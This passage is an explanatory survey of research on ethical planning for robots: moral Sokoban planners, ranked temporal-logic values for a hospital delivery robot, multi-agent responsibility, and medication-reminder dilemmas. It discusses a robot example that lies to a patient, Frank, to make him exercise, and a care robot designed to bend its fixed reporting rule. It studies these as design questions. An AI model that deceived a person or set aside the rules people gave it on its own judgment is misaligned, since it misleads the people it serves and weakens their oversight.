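The proof for utilitarianism adds two actions to an ordinary planning problem, each worth 1 point. The first is always available, but the agent can perform the second only after reaching the original goal. A plan consisting of just the first action scores 1. It is impermissible exactly when the original goal is reachable, because the agent could then have scored 2. Judging whether this plan is permissible therefore also determines whether the original goal can be reached.

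Stenseke concludes from results like these across moral theory that perfect moral machines are impossible. This applies to machines that must find the ideal answer in every case, but a particular robot may face much easier cases. The four-step medicine plan has only 16 combinations and a 12-step plan has 4,096, which a computer can simulate quickly if the model is small. Planners also solve many practical problems, even though planning is PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

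### Generating permissible plans

If a check finds that a finished plan is impermissible, the robot still needs another plan. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) modified a standard planner to search for plans that satisfy do-no-harm. The planner normally extends whichever partial plan has the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Benninger added a penalty for each avoidable harm. The planner could not discard harmful partial plans, because a later action might undo the harm.

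The tests used Sokoban, a puzzle game where a player pushes crates onto goal squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train, which crashes if it passes while a crate is on the tracks. The table gives results for the simplest version of the method, which searches for plans as usual and applies the do-no-harm test only to those that reach the goal.

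| Puzzle | Ordinary plan | Permissible plan | Time to find the permissible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 steps, train crashes | 10 steps | 0.002 seconds |
| 2 | 7 steps, cat dies | 9 steps | 0.035 seconds |
| 3 | 5 steps, cat dies | 22 steps | 0.216 seconds |
| 4 | 5 steps, cat dies | 22 steps | 851 seconds |

The ordinary planner took about a millisecond on each puzzle. On the fourth puzzle, the versions that tested every combination throughout the search found no plan within an hour. A version that penalised all harms, whoever caused them, and ran the full test only on finished plans took 744 seconds.

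Puzzle 4 is puzzle 3 with an unavoidable train crash at the first step. In puzzle 3, the permissible plan leaves no harm at the end, so the planner has nothing to test. In puzzle 4, the planner has to establish that the player didn't cause the crash, which means trying all 4,194,304 combinations of the plan's 22 actions. It can almost immediately reject plans that kill the cat, because it first tries doing nothing, in which case the cat survives.

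Confirming that a plan causes no harm can therefore take far longer than finding that it does. This matters for hospital robots because a hospital is full of illnesses and injuries that the robot didn't cause. If the model includes them as bad facts, almost every plan will resemble puzzle 4.

Testing only finished plans also lets the planner and the ethical test be separate programs. *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (Hayshi, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses external modules to check plans against legal and ethical norms.

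Benninger also found that the verdict can depend on how the modeller writes the actions. In one small puzzle, one crate is on the tracks and a second is beside them. The player plans to move right twice and push the second crate up onto the goal. The train then hits the first crate. If each action names its squares, as in "move from square A to square B", leaving out the first move makes the rest of the plan impossible, but the crash still happens, so the plan passes.

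If the actions are simply "move right" and "push up", leaving out the first move puts the player below the crate on the tracks, and the push happens to move the crate out of the train's way. The crash now counts as avoidable, so the plan fails. Benninger considers this stricter verdict correct. With actions written this way, the planner found a five-step plan that moves the crate off the tracks and onto the goal. But the software took 33 seconds to process even this small puzzle, so Benninger ran the four main tests with the version whose actions name squares, which can miss avoidable harms.

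The stricter verdict is hard to defend as a judgement about causing harm. The crate was on the tracks from the start, the player never touched it, and the train would have crashed even if the player had done nothing. The plan fails only because a garbled version of it would have prevented the crash by accident. There may be good reasons to require the player to clear the tracks, but they are reasons to prevent harm, which the do-no-harm principle was not supposed to cover.

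Benninger suggests changing the definition to forbid temporary avoidable harm as well. The planner could then discard a partial plan as soon as it did harm, which would probably make the search much faster. The change would also remove the need for permanent records of healed injuries, but it would rule out plans that cause brief pain for a patient's benefit.

### Explaining a robot's principle

You often can't tell which principle a robot is following from its verdict on one plan. Deontology, do-no-harm and do-no-instrumental-harm all forbid pushing the man off the footbridge, but for different reasons. Deontology forbids it because the act of pushing is wrong, do-no-harm because the push causes a death, and do-no-instrumental-harm because the death is a means to the goal. Someone who knows only that the plan is impermissible can't predict whether the robot will pull the lever.

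Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) had already developed HERA, a software library that lets robots judge single actions under several principles, and tried it on a robot called IMMANUEL. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, added a way to extract the reasons for a verdict from the logical formula that produced it. They distinguish sufficient reasons, which are enough to produce the verdict, from necessary reasons, without which the verdict would change. Double effect forbids the plan to push the man off the footbridge because pushing is wrong and because the plan uses his death as a means. Either reason is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary.

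*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to compare a robot's plan with one that a person suggests. Its example again comes from *Robot & Frank*. The robot is trying to get Frank to exercise, and it can either beg him or lie that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. In the model, Frank's health counts as good, begging as neutral and lying as bad in itself.

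Suppose the robot plans to lie to Frank, and a person checking its behaviour asks why it doesn't beg instead. The system changes the planning model so that the robot has to beg and can't lie, then runs the same planner again. It judges both plans under the principle the person has chosen. Under deontology, it explains that the original plan is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the alternative is permissible because begging is not. Under utilitarianism, it would judge the two plans equal, because both end with Frank healthy and the model gives no value to his being deceived. The person can then suggest further changes.

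The 2020 paper reported no test with users. In 2022, Krarup and colleagues ran a user study of explanations that compared two plans and explanations that covered only one. The results indicated that the explanations helped people understand the principles behind a robot's plans.

People who understand a robot's principle are better able to object to it, but the explanations are based on whatever utilities the modeller assigned. If the modeller had rated lying as neutral, the system would have explained that the robot may lie to Frank because lying to him is not bad.

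## How can a hospital delivery robot rank danger, delay and annoyance?

A designer may not know how many points to deduct for annoying a visitor, but still be sure that danger matters more. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that needs only this kind of ranking. The designer sorts the robot's values into ranks, and the planner compares plans one rank at a time. Weld and Etzioni's agent followed a fixed ranking, with dont-disturb rules above the goal and restore rules below it. In the newer model, the designer can move the goal up or down to suit the errand.

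### Values that cover the whole plan

Each value is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how facts change over time. "Always", written G, requires a condition to hold at every step. "Eventually", written F, requires it to hold at one step or more. With ¬ for "not", a blood delivery robot might have these two formulas:

- G ¬dangerous: the robot never does anything dangerous.
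- F destination: the robot reaches its destination at some point.

Two further operators, "next" and "until", allow more complicated values. One of the paper's examples is "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them".

To check a value, the planner simulates the plan, records the state after every action, and tests the value's formula against that record. A plan that breaks a visitor's ankle therefore violates "the visitor's ankle is never broken" even if the ankle later heals. Lindner and colleagues' definitions would need an extra fact to record the injury.

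### When no plan satisfies every value

Grandi and colleagues say that a robot faces a moral conflict when no plan of any length satisfies all its values. They use the term even when some of the values, such as not leaving doors open, have little to do with morality. Some conflicts depend on where the robot starts. Others arise from what its actions can do. For example, a robot with a noisy motor can never move silently. A few are logical contradictions, such as "the door is always open" and "the door is eventually closed".

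A robot in a moral conflict has to set some values aside. If its only rule is to give up as few values as possible, and it must either kill somebody or leave a door open, it will treat the two options as equally good because each gives up one value. Ranking the values solves this problem, because the planner then compares plans on the door only if they tie on killing.

A planner can compare plans within a rank in two ways. Under the qualitative method, one plan beats another if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other breaks, the planner can't compare them. Under the quantitative method, the planner counts the satisfied values, so it can always compare two plans, but the count depends on how the designer divided the values. "No patient is hurt" and "no visitor is hurt" count as two values, while "nobody is hurt" counts as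 one.

### The person in the corridor

In the paper's main example, a robot carries blood between storage areas in a hospital and sometimes delivers it for surgery. A person is standing in its way. The robot can ask the person to move and wait, or it can sound a loud air horn. In the model, its actions work as follows:

- **Ask** clears the way and makes "delayed" true.
- **Horn** clears the way and makes "annoyed" true. Near an operating theatre, it also makes "dangerous" true.
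- **Move** takes the robot to its destination if nobody is in the way.

The modellers simply stipulate that the horn is dangerous near the theatre, although giving such a label a meaning is hard in general.

The robot's highest value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its two goals are to reach its destination and to get there without delay.

| Value or goal | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
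|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | Met | Met, except near the theatre |
| Never annoying | Met | Broken |
| Eventually at the destination | Met | Met |
| Eventually at the destination without delay | Broken | Met |

Neither plan satisfies everything, so the choice depends on how the goals rank against the values. A number called the degree of morality sets the goals' position. With two ranks of values, the degree can be 1, 2 or 3, and a higher degree puts the goals lower.

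At 3, the planner ranks the goals last. Far from the theatre, the two plans tie on danger, but asking causes less annoyance, so the robot asks without the planner comparing the delays.

At setting 2, the goals rank above annoyance but below danger. Grandi and colleagues suggest this setting for an urgent delivery to an operation already under way. The plans again tie on danger, so the planner compares them on the goals next. Sounding the horn meets both goals and asking meets only one, so the robot sounds the horn. In the same situation near the theatre, sounding the horn is more dangerous than asking, so the robot asks, however urgent the delivery.

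At setting 1, the goals come first, and the robot would sound the horn even beside the operating theatre. Grandi and colleagues therefore restrict this robot to settings 2 and 3.

| Degree of morality | Order of priorities | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Danger, annoyance, goals | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | Danger, goals, annoyance | Horn | Ask |
| 1 (barred) | Goals, danger, annoyance | Horn | Horn |

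In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Grandi and colleagues call the degree of morality possibly the model's most significant feature, because it should let robots handle goals of very different urgency. The name is odd for this example because the robot becomes "less moral" in order to get blood to a patient sooner, which many people would consider the more moral choice. The model treats the delivery as the robot's own desire and includes no value for the patient's welfare. A designer could instead add "the patient gets blood in time" as a value ranked between danger and annoyance. Either way, the planner doesn't work out how urgent a delivery is, so it needs that information from another source.

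### Easy comparisons and hard searches

To compare two finished plans, the planner simulates each one, checks every value against the two records and goes down the ranks until one plan does better. Grandi and colleagues prove that this takes only polynomial time. The choice is easy to explain because a single rank always decides it. For example, when the robot asks at setting 3, the whole explanation is that the horn would have annoyed someone.

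Finding the plans is much harder. Detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning, because the planner has to work out whether any plan could satisfy all the values at once. Deciding whether a better plan exists within a given length is also PSPACE-complete. The method in the proof compares every possible plan with the current one. It needs little memory because it holds only two plans at a time, but it can take an extremely long time. The three actions in the corridor example allow about 3.5 billion plans of 20 steps.

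Grandi and colleagues accept that a robot often can't guarantee its plan is the best. They suggest looking for approximate methods or for simpler languages that make the search faster. The corridor example is a worked illustration, and they left tests on robots for future work.

### What strict ranking loses

A planner that uses weights might accept one dangerous act to avoid annoying enough people. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), Grandi, Lorini and Parker explained that they chose ranks so that no number of lesser values, such as politeness, could override safety.

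Weights can give the same guarantee if they rise steeply enough with rank. Rahmani and O'Kane (2020), in *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, plan for a retirement-home entertainment robot with a compulsory mission and a ranked list of preferences. With three preferences, their formula sets a penalty of 9 for breaking the first, 3 for the second and 1 for the third. Breaking both lower preferences adds up to a penalty of 4, so the planner never breaks the first to satisfy the other two.

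The guarantee can do harm in an emergency. Suppose the robot is carrying blood to a patient who is bleeding heavily on the operating table, and somebody is blocking the corridor outside. Sounding the horn once might startle the surgeon slightly, but the patient might die if the robot waits. The robot must still ask and wait, because any breach of a higher value outweighs any gain in a lower one. Such a case is plausible, since urgent blood is often going to an operating theatre.

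The model also treats each value as either met or broken, so a ten-second delay breaks "without delay" as completely as a ten-minute one. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less able to express values that tend to be satisfied by degree. A designer could add thresholds, with one value for arriving within a minute of the expected time and another for arriving within ten, ranked differently. A 61-second delay would still count the same as a nine-minute one.

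Once a plan has broken a value, breaking it again doesn't count further against the plan. After one blast of the horn, "never annoying" is false for the whole plan, so nine more blasts make no difference at that rank. This problem is more serious for the top-ranked value, avoiding danger. If the robot can't avoid one dangerous act, a plan with five ties with a plan that has one, and the choice between them depends on the lower-ranked values. Grandi and colleagues note that Dennis and colleagues' model for unmanned aircraft can track repeated violations. However, that model attaches each violation to a single action and can't express values about how a whole plan unfolds.

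Ranks are also awkward to use when outcomes are uncertain. In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li and colleagues (2023) score how badly each possible course of events fails a set of ranked preferences, and look for the policy with the lowest expected score. This brings back trade-offs between priorities, because a small enough chance of breaking a high priority can add less to the expected score than the certainty of breaking a low one.

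### When other people are also choosing

In the corridor model, the person always moves when asked, but real people make their own choices. The 2023 paper extends the model to several agents, using the example of a childcare robot that shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. The robot has three values, in order of priority: each child ends up with at least one toy, nobody ever takes a toy from someone else, and the children end up with equal numbers.

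If the robot has two toys, it gives one to each child and satisfies all its values. If it has only one, it faces a moral conflict, and under this ranking it gives the toy to one of the children. If the designer swaps the first and third values, the robot keeps the toy, because the children are equal when neither has one.

These solutions assume that one planner controls everybody. A robot that controls only itself has to choose without knowing what the children will do. If it compares plans by their worst outcomes, they all tie, because any plan can end badly if Adam blocks every handover while Beth grabs toys. The robot then has no reason to avoid snatching toys itself. Comparing plans by their best outcomes rules out snatching but fails elsewhere, for example when several agents could empty a bin. The best outcome of doing nothing is that somebody else empties it, which is as good as the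 robot emptying it.

Grandi and colleagues suggest that the robot should also consider what it might be to blame for. An agent is passively blameworthy for breaking a value if it could have prevented the breach, given what everyone else did. It is actively blameworthy if its plan guaranteed a breach that was otherwise avoidable. An agent has a reason to empty the bin because it risks passive blame if it doesn't. A robot that snatches a toy is actively to blame, but one that doesn't is blameless even if Adam snatches a toy from Beth.

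*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) applies the idea to two vehicles at a junction. Each can move or wait, and they collide if both move at the same time. After a collision, each vehicle is passively responsible because it could have waited, but neither is actively responsible because the other could have waited too.

The paper proves that if every agent follows a plan that carries no risk of passive responsibility for a bad outcome, that outcome won't happen unless it was inevitable. This holds even if the agents don't communicate and none of them could prevent the outcome alone. But at the junction, a vehicle that doesn't know whether the other has already crossed can rule out responsibility for a collision only by never moving, which makes it actively responsible for failing to cross.

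A planner therefore has to consider responsibility for several values together. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) does this using the example of a robot that cleans a shopping centre and a customer who may get in its way. If the robot can start at either end of the building and the customer may block either one, the end the robot didn't choose might turn out to have been better. It seems unfair to blame the robot for guessing wrong.

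The paper therefore allows excuses. A robot has an excuse for not following another plan if its own plan would have done better under at least one possible choice by the other agents. It has no excuse if the other plan would never have been worse and was better this time. One plan dominates another if it is always at least as good and sometimes better. The paper proves that a robot minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other plan dominates its own.

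This standard is very lenient because the model has no probabilities. A robot that drives through a crowded corridor has an excuse if somebody might have locked the door to the empty corridor, however unlikely that was. Parker and colleagues had already said in their 2023 paper that it would be more intuitive to hold agents responsible only for reasonably likely outcomes.

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025) gives algorithms for checking responsibility and shows how the answer depends on what the agent can assume about its surroundings. A robot that waters a plant is actively responsible for the plant getting water if it might or might not rain, but not if rain is certain, because the plant would then have got water anyway. Checking active responsibility can be extremely slow, since the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula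 describing the surroundings.

A small simulation in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection* (Parker, 2023) gives some idea of how these ways of choosing perform. It paired two agents, each with four possible actions, and randomly decided which of four values each pair of actions would satisfy. It used numerical weights for the values instead of ranks. One type of agent minimised regret, meaning the largest gap between what happened and what the agent could have achieved given the other's action. The table shows average scores over 100,000 rounds when both agents gave the values the same weights.

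| How the agent chooses | Paired with its own type | Paired with an agent acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 33.2 | 9.0 |
| Worst possible outcome | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Least regret | 21.9 | 13.7 |

Optimism worked best when the other agent shared the same values and chose sensibly, while minimising regret worked best when the other agent was unpredictable. A hospital visitor who has just heard an air horn may be closer to the unpredictable agent. A single planner choosing for both agents averaged 48.5, well above any pair choosing separately. Parker calls the experiment preliminary because each plan was only one action long and the outcomes were random.

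## How do robots handle medication, from delivery to a missed dose?

In the hospital model of Grandi and colleagues, a robot delivering blood can be late or annoy people, but it always carries the right blood. With medication, the robot might bring the wrong medicine, or the patient might refuse to take the correct medicine. Researchers have treated these problems separately, using a task planner for delivery and a much simpler kind of decision rule for refusal.

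### Delivering the right medicine

Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, describe a simulated care robot that plans its deliveries in PDDL. It has to fetch an antibiotic from one of two pharmacies and vitamin D from one of two supply rooms, then leave both on the patient's bedside table. The domain also includes mistakes. The robot may pick up a painkiller or insulin instead, in which case a checking action shows that the medicine is wrong and the robot puts it down. In simplified form, the handover looks like this:

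```
(:action deliver-on-bedside-table
  :precondition (and (has-medication) (has-supplement)
                     (correct-medication) (correct-supplement))
  :effect (delivered robot1))
```

The precondition is a hard constraint against delivering a medicine that failed the check, and it is the only place where the model accounts for harm from the medicine. The domain has no fact for a poisoned patient and no number for how bad that would be, so it treats bringing insulin by mistake the same as bringing a painkiller by mistake. This makes no difference as long as the check always works. If it sometimes failed, the planner would need data on which mistakes can kill to determine when a second check was worth the time.

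The planner's "safety" factor measures only the chance of meeting obstacles or staff on each route. It is one of five factors, along with time, battery use, closeness to the patient and the way the robot approaches the bed. The robot learns how to weight them from the patient's ratings, without input from the people in the corridors. In tests with five invented patients, the learned weights came close to the patient's true preferences in all 25 runs. For patients who cared most about speed, the robot tended to take shorter routes, even through riskier corridors.

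Kungurtsev and colleagues want a care robot whose user can refuse any activity. But in their medication domain, the robot reaches its goal when the medicine is on the table. The domain has no action for refusing and no fact for whether the patient took the pill.

### The medication dilemma

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, start where the delivery ends. A robot reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the dose. It has three options:

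- **Report** the missed dose to an off-site care worker immediately. This protects her health but may override her wishes.
- **Record** it in a log, which a care worker reviews several times a week. This respects her choice, but help may come late.
- **Remind** her again. This leaves the choice with her, but a robot that keeps doing it is in effect only recording.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson adapted the dilemma from work in medical ethics. Their chapter in *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier, begins with a human healthcare worker whose patient, a competent adult, has rejected a recommended treatment. The worker can either accept the patient's decision or try again to change her mind.

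Three duties are relevant to the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming her and to do her good. The Andersons treat them as prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so the Andersons set out to learn one from examples.

### Learning a rule from agreed cases

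Each action receives a score for each duty, which shows whether it satisfies or violates the duty and to which of two degrees. The Andersons excluded the worst score for autonomy because nobody in their cases would force treatment on a patient. That left 18 possible kinds of case. They gave the software the answers that ethicists had reached for four of them, and it produced a rule that also covered the other 14 correctly. Under this rule, a worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a large benefit.

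A patient's refusal is fully autonomous only if she means it and understands the consequences. She must also be free enough of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of inner pressure, such as pain, irrational fear or the effects of medication.

The Andersons reused this rule in EthEl, a medication reminder system, where notifying an overseer takes the place of trying again. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reconstruct the scores for a patient who refuses a medicine that would only make her a little more comfortable:

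| Action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Her refusal does no harm and loses only a small benefit, so under the rule, the system should not notify anyone. The result is the same on the Andersons' own scale, where notifying would score −1 for autonomy because they count another attempt at persuasion as a minimal violation. If missing the dose would hurt her and her refusal was not fully autonomous, the rule would favour notifying.

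A reminder robot will struggle to apply that condition. It would have to work out from silence, or a reply of "later", whether the patient was confused, frightened or just busy. In describing the reminder system's behavior, the Andersons mention only harm and lost benefit as reasons for it to send a notification. The robot might therefore report a patient who understands the risk and still refuses, although under the original rule she would have been left alone.

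The Andersons also ran EthEl on Nao, a small humanoid robot. It could find the patient, bring the medicine, hold a simple conversation and email an overseer. The Andersons believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. According to AZoRobotics, Nao would back off if a patient refused a painkiller, but might insist or report the refusal if the medicine was vital.

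In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) went further and let the software build its list of duties from scratch through a dialogue with an ethicist. In their example, a car may take over from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control and leaving her alone score the same on avoiding a collision and staying in lane, but taking control scores −1 on respecting her autonomy and leaving her alone scores 1. The ethicist prefers leaving her alone. The software subtracts the scores for taking control from those for leaving her alone and stores the result, (0, 0, 2), as a right answer and (0, 0, −2) as a wrong one.

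The software starts with a general rule that accepts both answers, then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule rejects the wrong one. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of her lane and the ethicist wants the car to take over. No single set of minimums fits both cases, so the software adds a second set. An action is now preferred if it is at least 1 point better at staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 point worse on either lane-keeping or autonomy.

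After two cases, the rule still has no condition about avoiding collisions, because a collision didn't decide either case. Later cases add that condition. If the ethicist enters a case with the same scores as an earlier one but the opposite answer, the software detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a new feature or use a finer scale.

The rule uses thresholds because the Andersons had earlier proved that fixed weights could not capture how the duties interact. Thresholds also help against an objection from Hooker and Kim, who imagine a company that has a manager jailed on false testimony to raise its share price. They argue that if 10,000 people each gain 1 point, the violation of her autonomy has to count for −10,001 to stop the plan, but only −2 if one person gains. This is a serious problem for a system that adds up scores, but a threshold rule can set a limit that no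 amount of benefit overrides.

### How far do ethicists agree?

To test GenEth's rules, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the software 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority chose the software's answer on every question.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because about 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the software, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the software every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again after a patient refuses treatment, the question the Andersons' first rule was meant to settle. Agreement was clearer on medication reminders.

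The Andersons say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may face such a decision anyway, and that doing nothing is also a choice. They also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are good training data, citing experiments in which morally irrelevant details swayed people's judgements.

Even complete agreement about cases would not show which moral theory is correct. In another chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics*, Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock argue that a utilitarian robot would reach the same verdict as the Andersons' robot in the medication case. Their version of utilitarianism requires an outcome that is good enough, not necessarily the best.

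### Choosing one action at a time

The Andersons' method selects single actions and does not plan sequences. They illustrate it with an imagined day in an assisted living facility. The robot, EthEl, finishes charging and goes round the residents offering help. When it reminds one man to take a medicine that will keep him comfortable, he is deep in conversation and says he will take it later. The robot accepts this, because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the man will soon be in a lot of pain without the dose. When he ignores the reminder, the robot explains the problem, gets no answer and goes to find a nurse.

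At each step, EthEl scores the available actions and takes the one with the highest score. Its behaviour changes over the day because the scores change, but it never compares sequences of actions. A planner might calculate at ten o'clock that the robot must charge now to deliver a reminder at noon, whereas EthEl charges when its need for power outranks its other duties, regardless of what is due next.

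The Andersons recognise that the option that looks better now may be one the robot could postpone, while the other cannot wait. They leave such comparisons to future research. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later used the same approach, based on cases and principles, in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

### A robot that can bend its rules

Ramanayake and Nallur's robot has two fixed rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. The second rule would settle the dilemma immediately, so the researchers let the robot break it when there is a good enough reason, which they call pro-social rule bending.

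The robot first checks each possible action against the rules, then scores it for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. The wellbeing score depends on how much the medicine matters and how many doses she has missed. Obeying an instruction scores 1 for autonomy, recording a missed dose 0.5, reporting it −0.7 and physically restraining her −1. Each further reminder scores 0.1 lower than the last, so the seventh gets the same autonomy score as reporting the missed dose.

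These scores make sense only if the resident meant to skip the dose. If she pressed "acknowledge" and then forgot, another reminder would help her do what she intended, but the robot would still count it against her autonomy.

The robot next looks up the three most similar cases in a library of judgements by a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience. If the rules and the practitioner agree, the robot follows them. If they disagree, the decision depends on the robot's "character", three settings for how much weight it gives to autonomy, how much it gives to wellbeing and how much risk it will accept. An action that breaks a rule is acceptable only if the practitioner supports it, it does enough for the value the practitioner had in mind (autonomy or wellbeing) without badly damaging the other, and the risk is within the robot's limit.

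The researchers simulated four characters. In every run, the resident kept snoozing and acknowledging the reminders without taking the medicine. They varied the medicine and whether she had already missed two doses. In the table, "reports at once" means the robot told the care worker the first time the resident acknowledged a reminder and did not take the dose.

| Medicine | Doses already missed | Autonomy, low risk | Autonomy, high risk | Moderate on all three | Wellbeing, high risk |
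|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then reports |
| Painkiller | 2 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood pressure | 0 | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once |
| Blood pressure | 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
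| Insulin | 0 or 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

Character mattered only when the stakes were fairly low. With insulin, where a missed dose can be fatal, the practitioner agreed with the rule, and no character could override both.

The cautious robot kept reminding the resident about a painkiller until the simulation ended because it judged one action at a time. It gave her autonomy too much weight to report her and gave risk too much weight to let the matter rest, so another reminder scored best at every step. A planner that evaluated the whole sequence could have counted the combined burden of the reminders and predicted that they would achieve no more than a note in the log.

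Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings averaged 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot's nagging about the painkiller.

However, the researchers had asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so the ratings partly measure how consistently a robot acted in character. A robot could score well by reliably making the wrong decisions that its character would predict. One ethicist gave the two autonomy-minded robots only 3 for reporting a resident who had missed two doses of blood pressure medicine, explaining that robots with such characters should have done more to respect her autonomy, even against the expert's opinion.

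A care home could adjust such a robot by changing its character or editing its library of cases. However, no adjustment makes it report a missed painkiller immediately but only record a missed blood pressure pill, because any character with enough concern to trigger the first report would also trigger a report for the second. Ramanayake and Nallur say they simplified the dilemma and the setting to illustrate the idea, and that the system is not ready for real homes.

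### When a nurse forces the medicine

Neither team lets its robot force a patient to take medicine. Experiments at the University of Helsinki suggest that many people would object if a robot did. Medical Xpress' *Can robots have morals?* (2022) reports that Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked people to judge a fictional nurse, human or robot, whom a chief physician had ordered to medicate a patient against the patient's will. Participants rated the nurse's decision from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more moral decisions.

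They accepted the nurse's decision to disobey the order, whether the nurse was a human or a robot. They also accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate the patient by force, but found the same decision unacceptable from a robot. Further studies varied how competent the nurse was, whether the patient lived or died, and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI.

In one version, the patient died during the night from a sudden illness unrelated to the nurse's decision. Participants held the human nurse more responsible for the death than they held the robot. People therefore seem to allow a robot less authority over a patient but also blame it less for bad outcomes. Laakasuo says the finding about blame may be the most worrying one.

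The difference is hard to represent with the planning principles in Lindner and colleagues' work, which evaluate plans by their actions and results. Under these principles, two nurses who give the same injection with the same outcome would be judged the same. A modeller could give "robot forces medication" a worse utility than "human forces medication", but would first have to decide whether the public's reaction is a moral reason or a prejudice against machines. The experiments can't settle that question, and people's judgements about a short story may not match those of patients who have lived with a care robot for a year.

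### Respecting a refusal or stepping in

Reporting a patient is much milder than forcing her, and researchers disagree about whether it violates her autonomy. Ramanayake and Nallur score it as badly as disobeying her. Hooker and Kim say it need not be a violation, because autonomy concerns what a person is trying to do, and notifying a supervisor doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. Even if she would prefer that the supervisor not find out, they don't count that preference as a plan of action.

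Their example is someone who intends to cross a road once no cars are coming. Pulling her back from an empty road interferes with her plan, but pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not, since she never planned to cross in front of one. On this view, a robot that reports even a missed painkiller doesn't interfere with the patient's autonomy unless the report has further consequences, such as the loss of privileges she meant to use.

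That seems too narrow, because a person can reasonably care who knows about her health even if the knowledge never restricts her. Reporting may also make missed doses harder to detect, since a resident who learns that the robot reports every missed pill has a reason to hide the next one. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that the way a system handles refusals can affect a resident's trust, dignity and quality of life.

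The case for reporting a refused dose is that the refusal may not express what the patient wants. She may be in pain, confused by another drug or mistaken about what the medicine does, and a nurse can find out much better than a robot can. The Andersons suggest that most people would want a robot to respect their autonomy in old age, and to override it only if they would otherwise suffer harm or lose a considerable benefit, and then only by calling someone to talk things over. Failing to report a refusal could also lead to the death of a patient who needs insulin, whereas an unnecessary report leads to an awkward conversation.

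That argument is strong for a vital medicine but weak for a painkiller, because the patient is the best judge of her own discomfort. For medicines between these two, a care home could ask residents in advance which missed doses they want the robot to report. Hooker and Kim argue that prior consent would make reporting acceptable even if it led to lost privileges, provided that staff discuss the consequences with each resident instead of handing over papers to sign. The resident must also have a realistic alternative, because she has not freely consented if agreeing to the reports is the only way to get a room.

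## How are ethical principles turned into rules for an ordinary planner?

Ramanayake and Nallur's reminder robot and the Andersons' EthEl each needed their own decision software. Engineers who want to keep a working planner can instead write the ethics into the planning model, in a form that standard planners already process. Martin Jedwabny, Pierre Bisquert and Madalina Croitoru developed one way to do this in Montpellier between 2020 and 2022. Researchers at the University of New South Wales have since tried using a language model to write the rules.

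### A drive to hospital

*Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has to take its passengers from their house to a hospital as fast as possible. It can take a slow side road or a fast highway with a toll barrier, where it must present an identity. The vehicle can present its own identity and get a fine, or avoid the fine by lying and presenting a false one. The barrier opens in both cases.

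The model records where the vehicle is, whether the barrier is open, and whether the vehicle has a fine, has lied or has taken the highway. Being at the hospital is worth 10, having taken the highway 5, having a fine −6 and having lied −2. Everything else is worth 0. As in Lindner and colleagues' definitions, a plan's value is the sum of the numbers for everything that is true in its final state.

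| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Side road | 10 | 10 |
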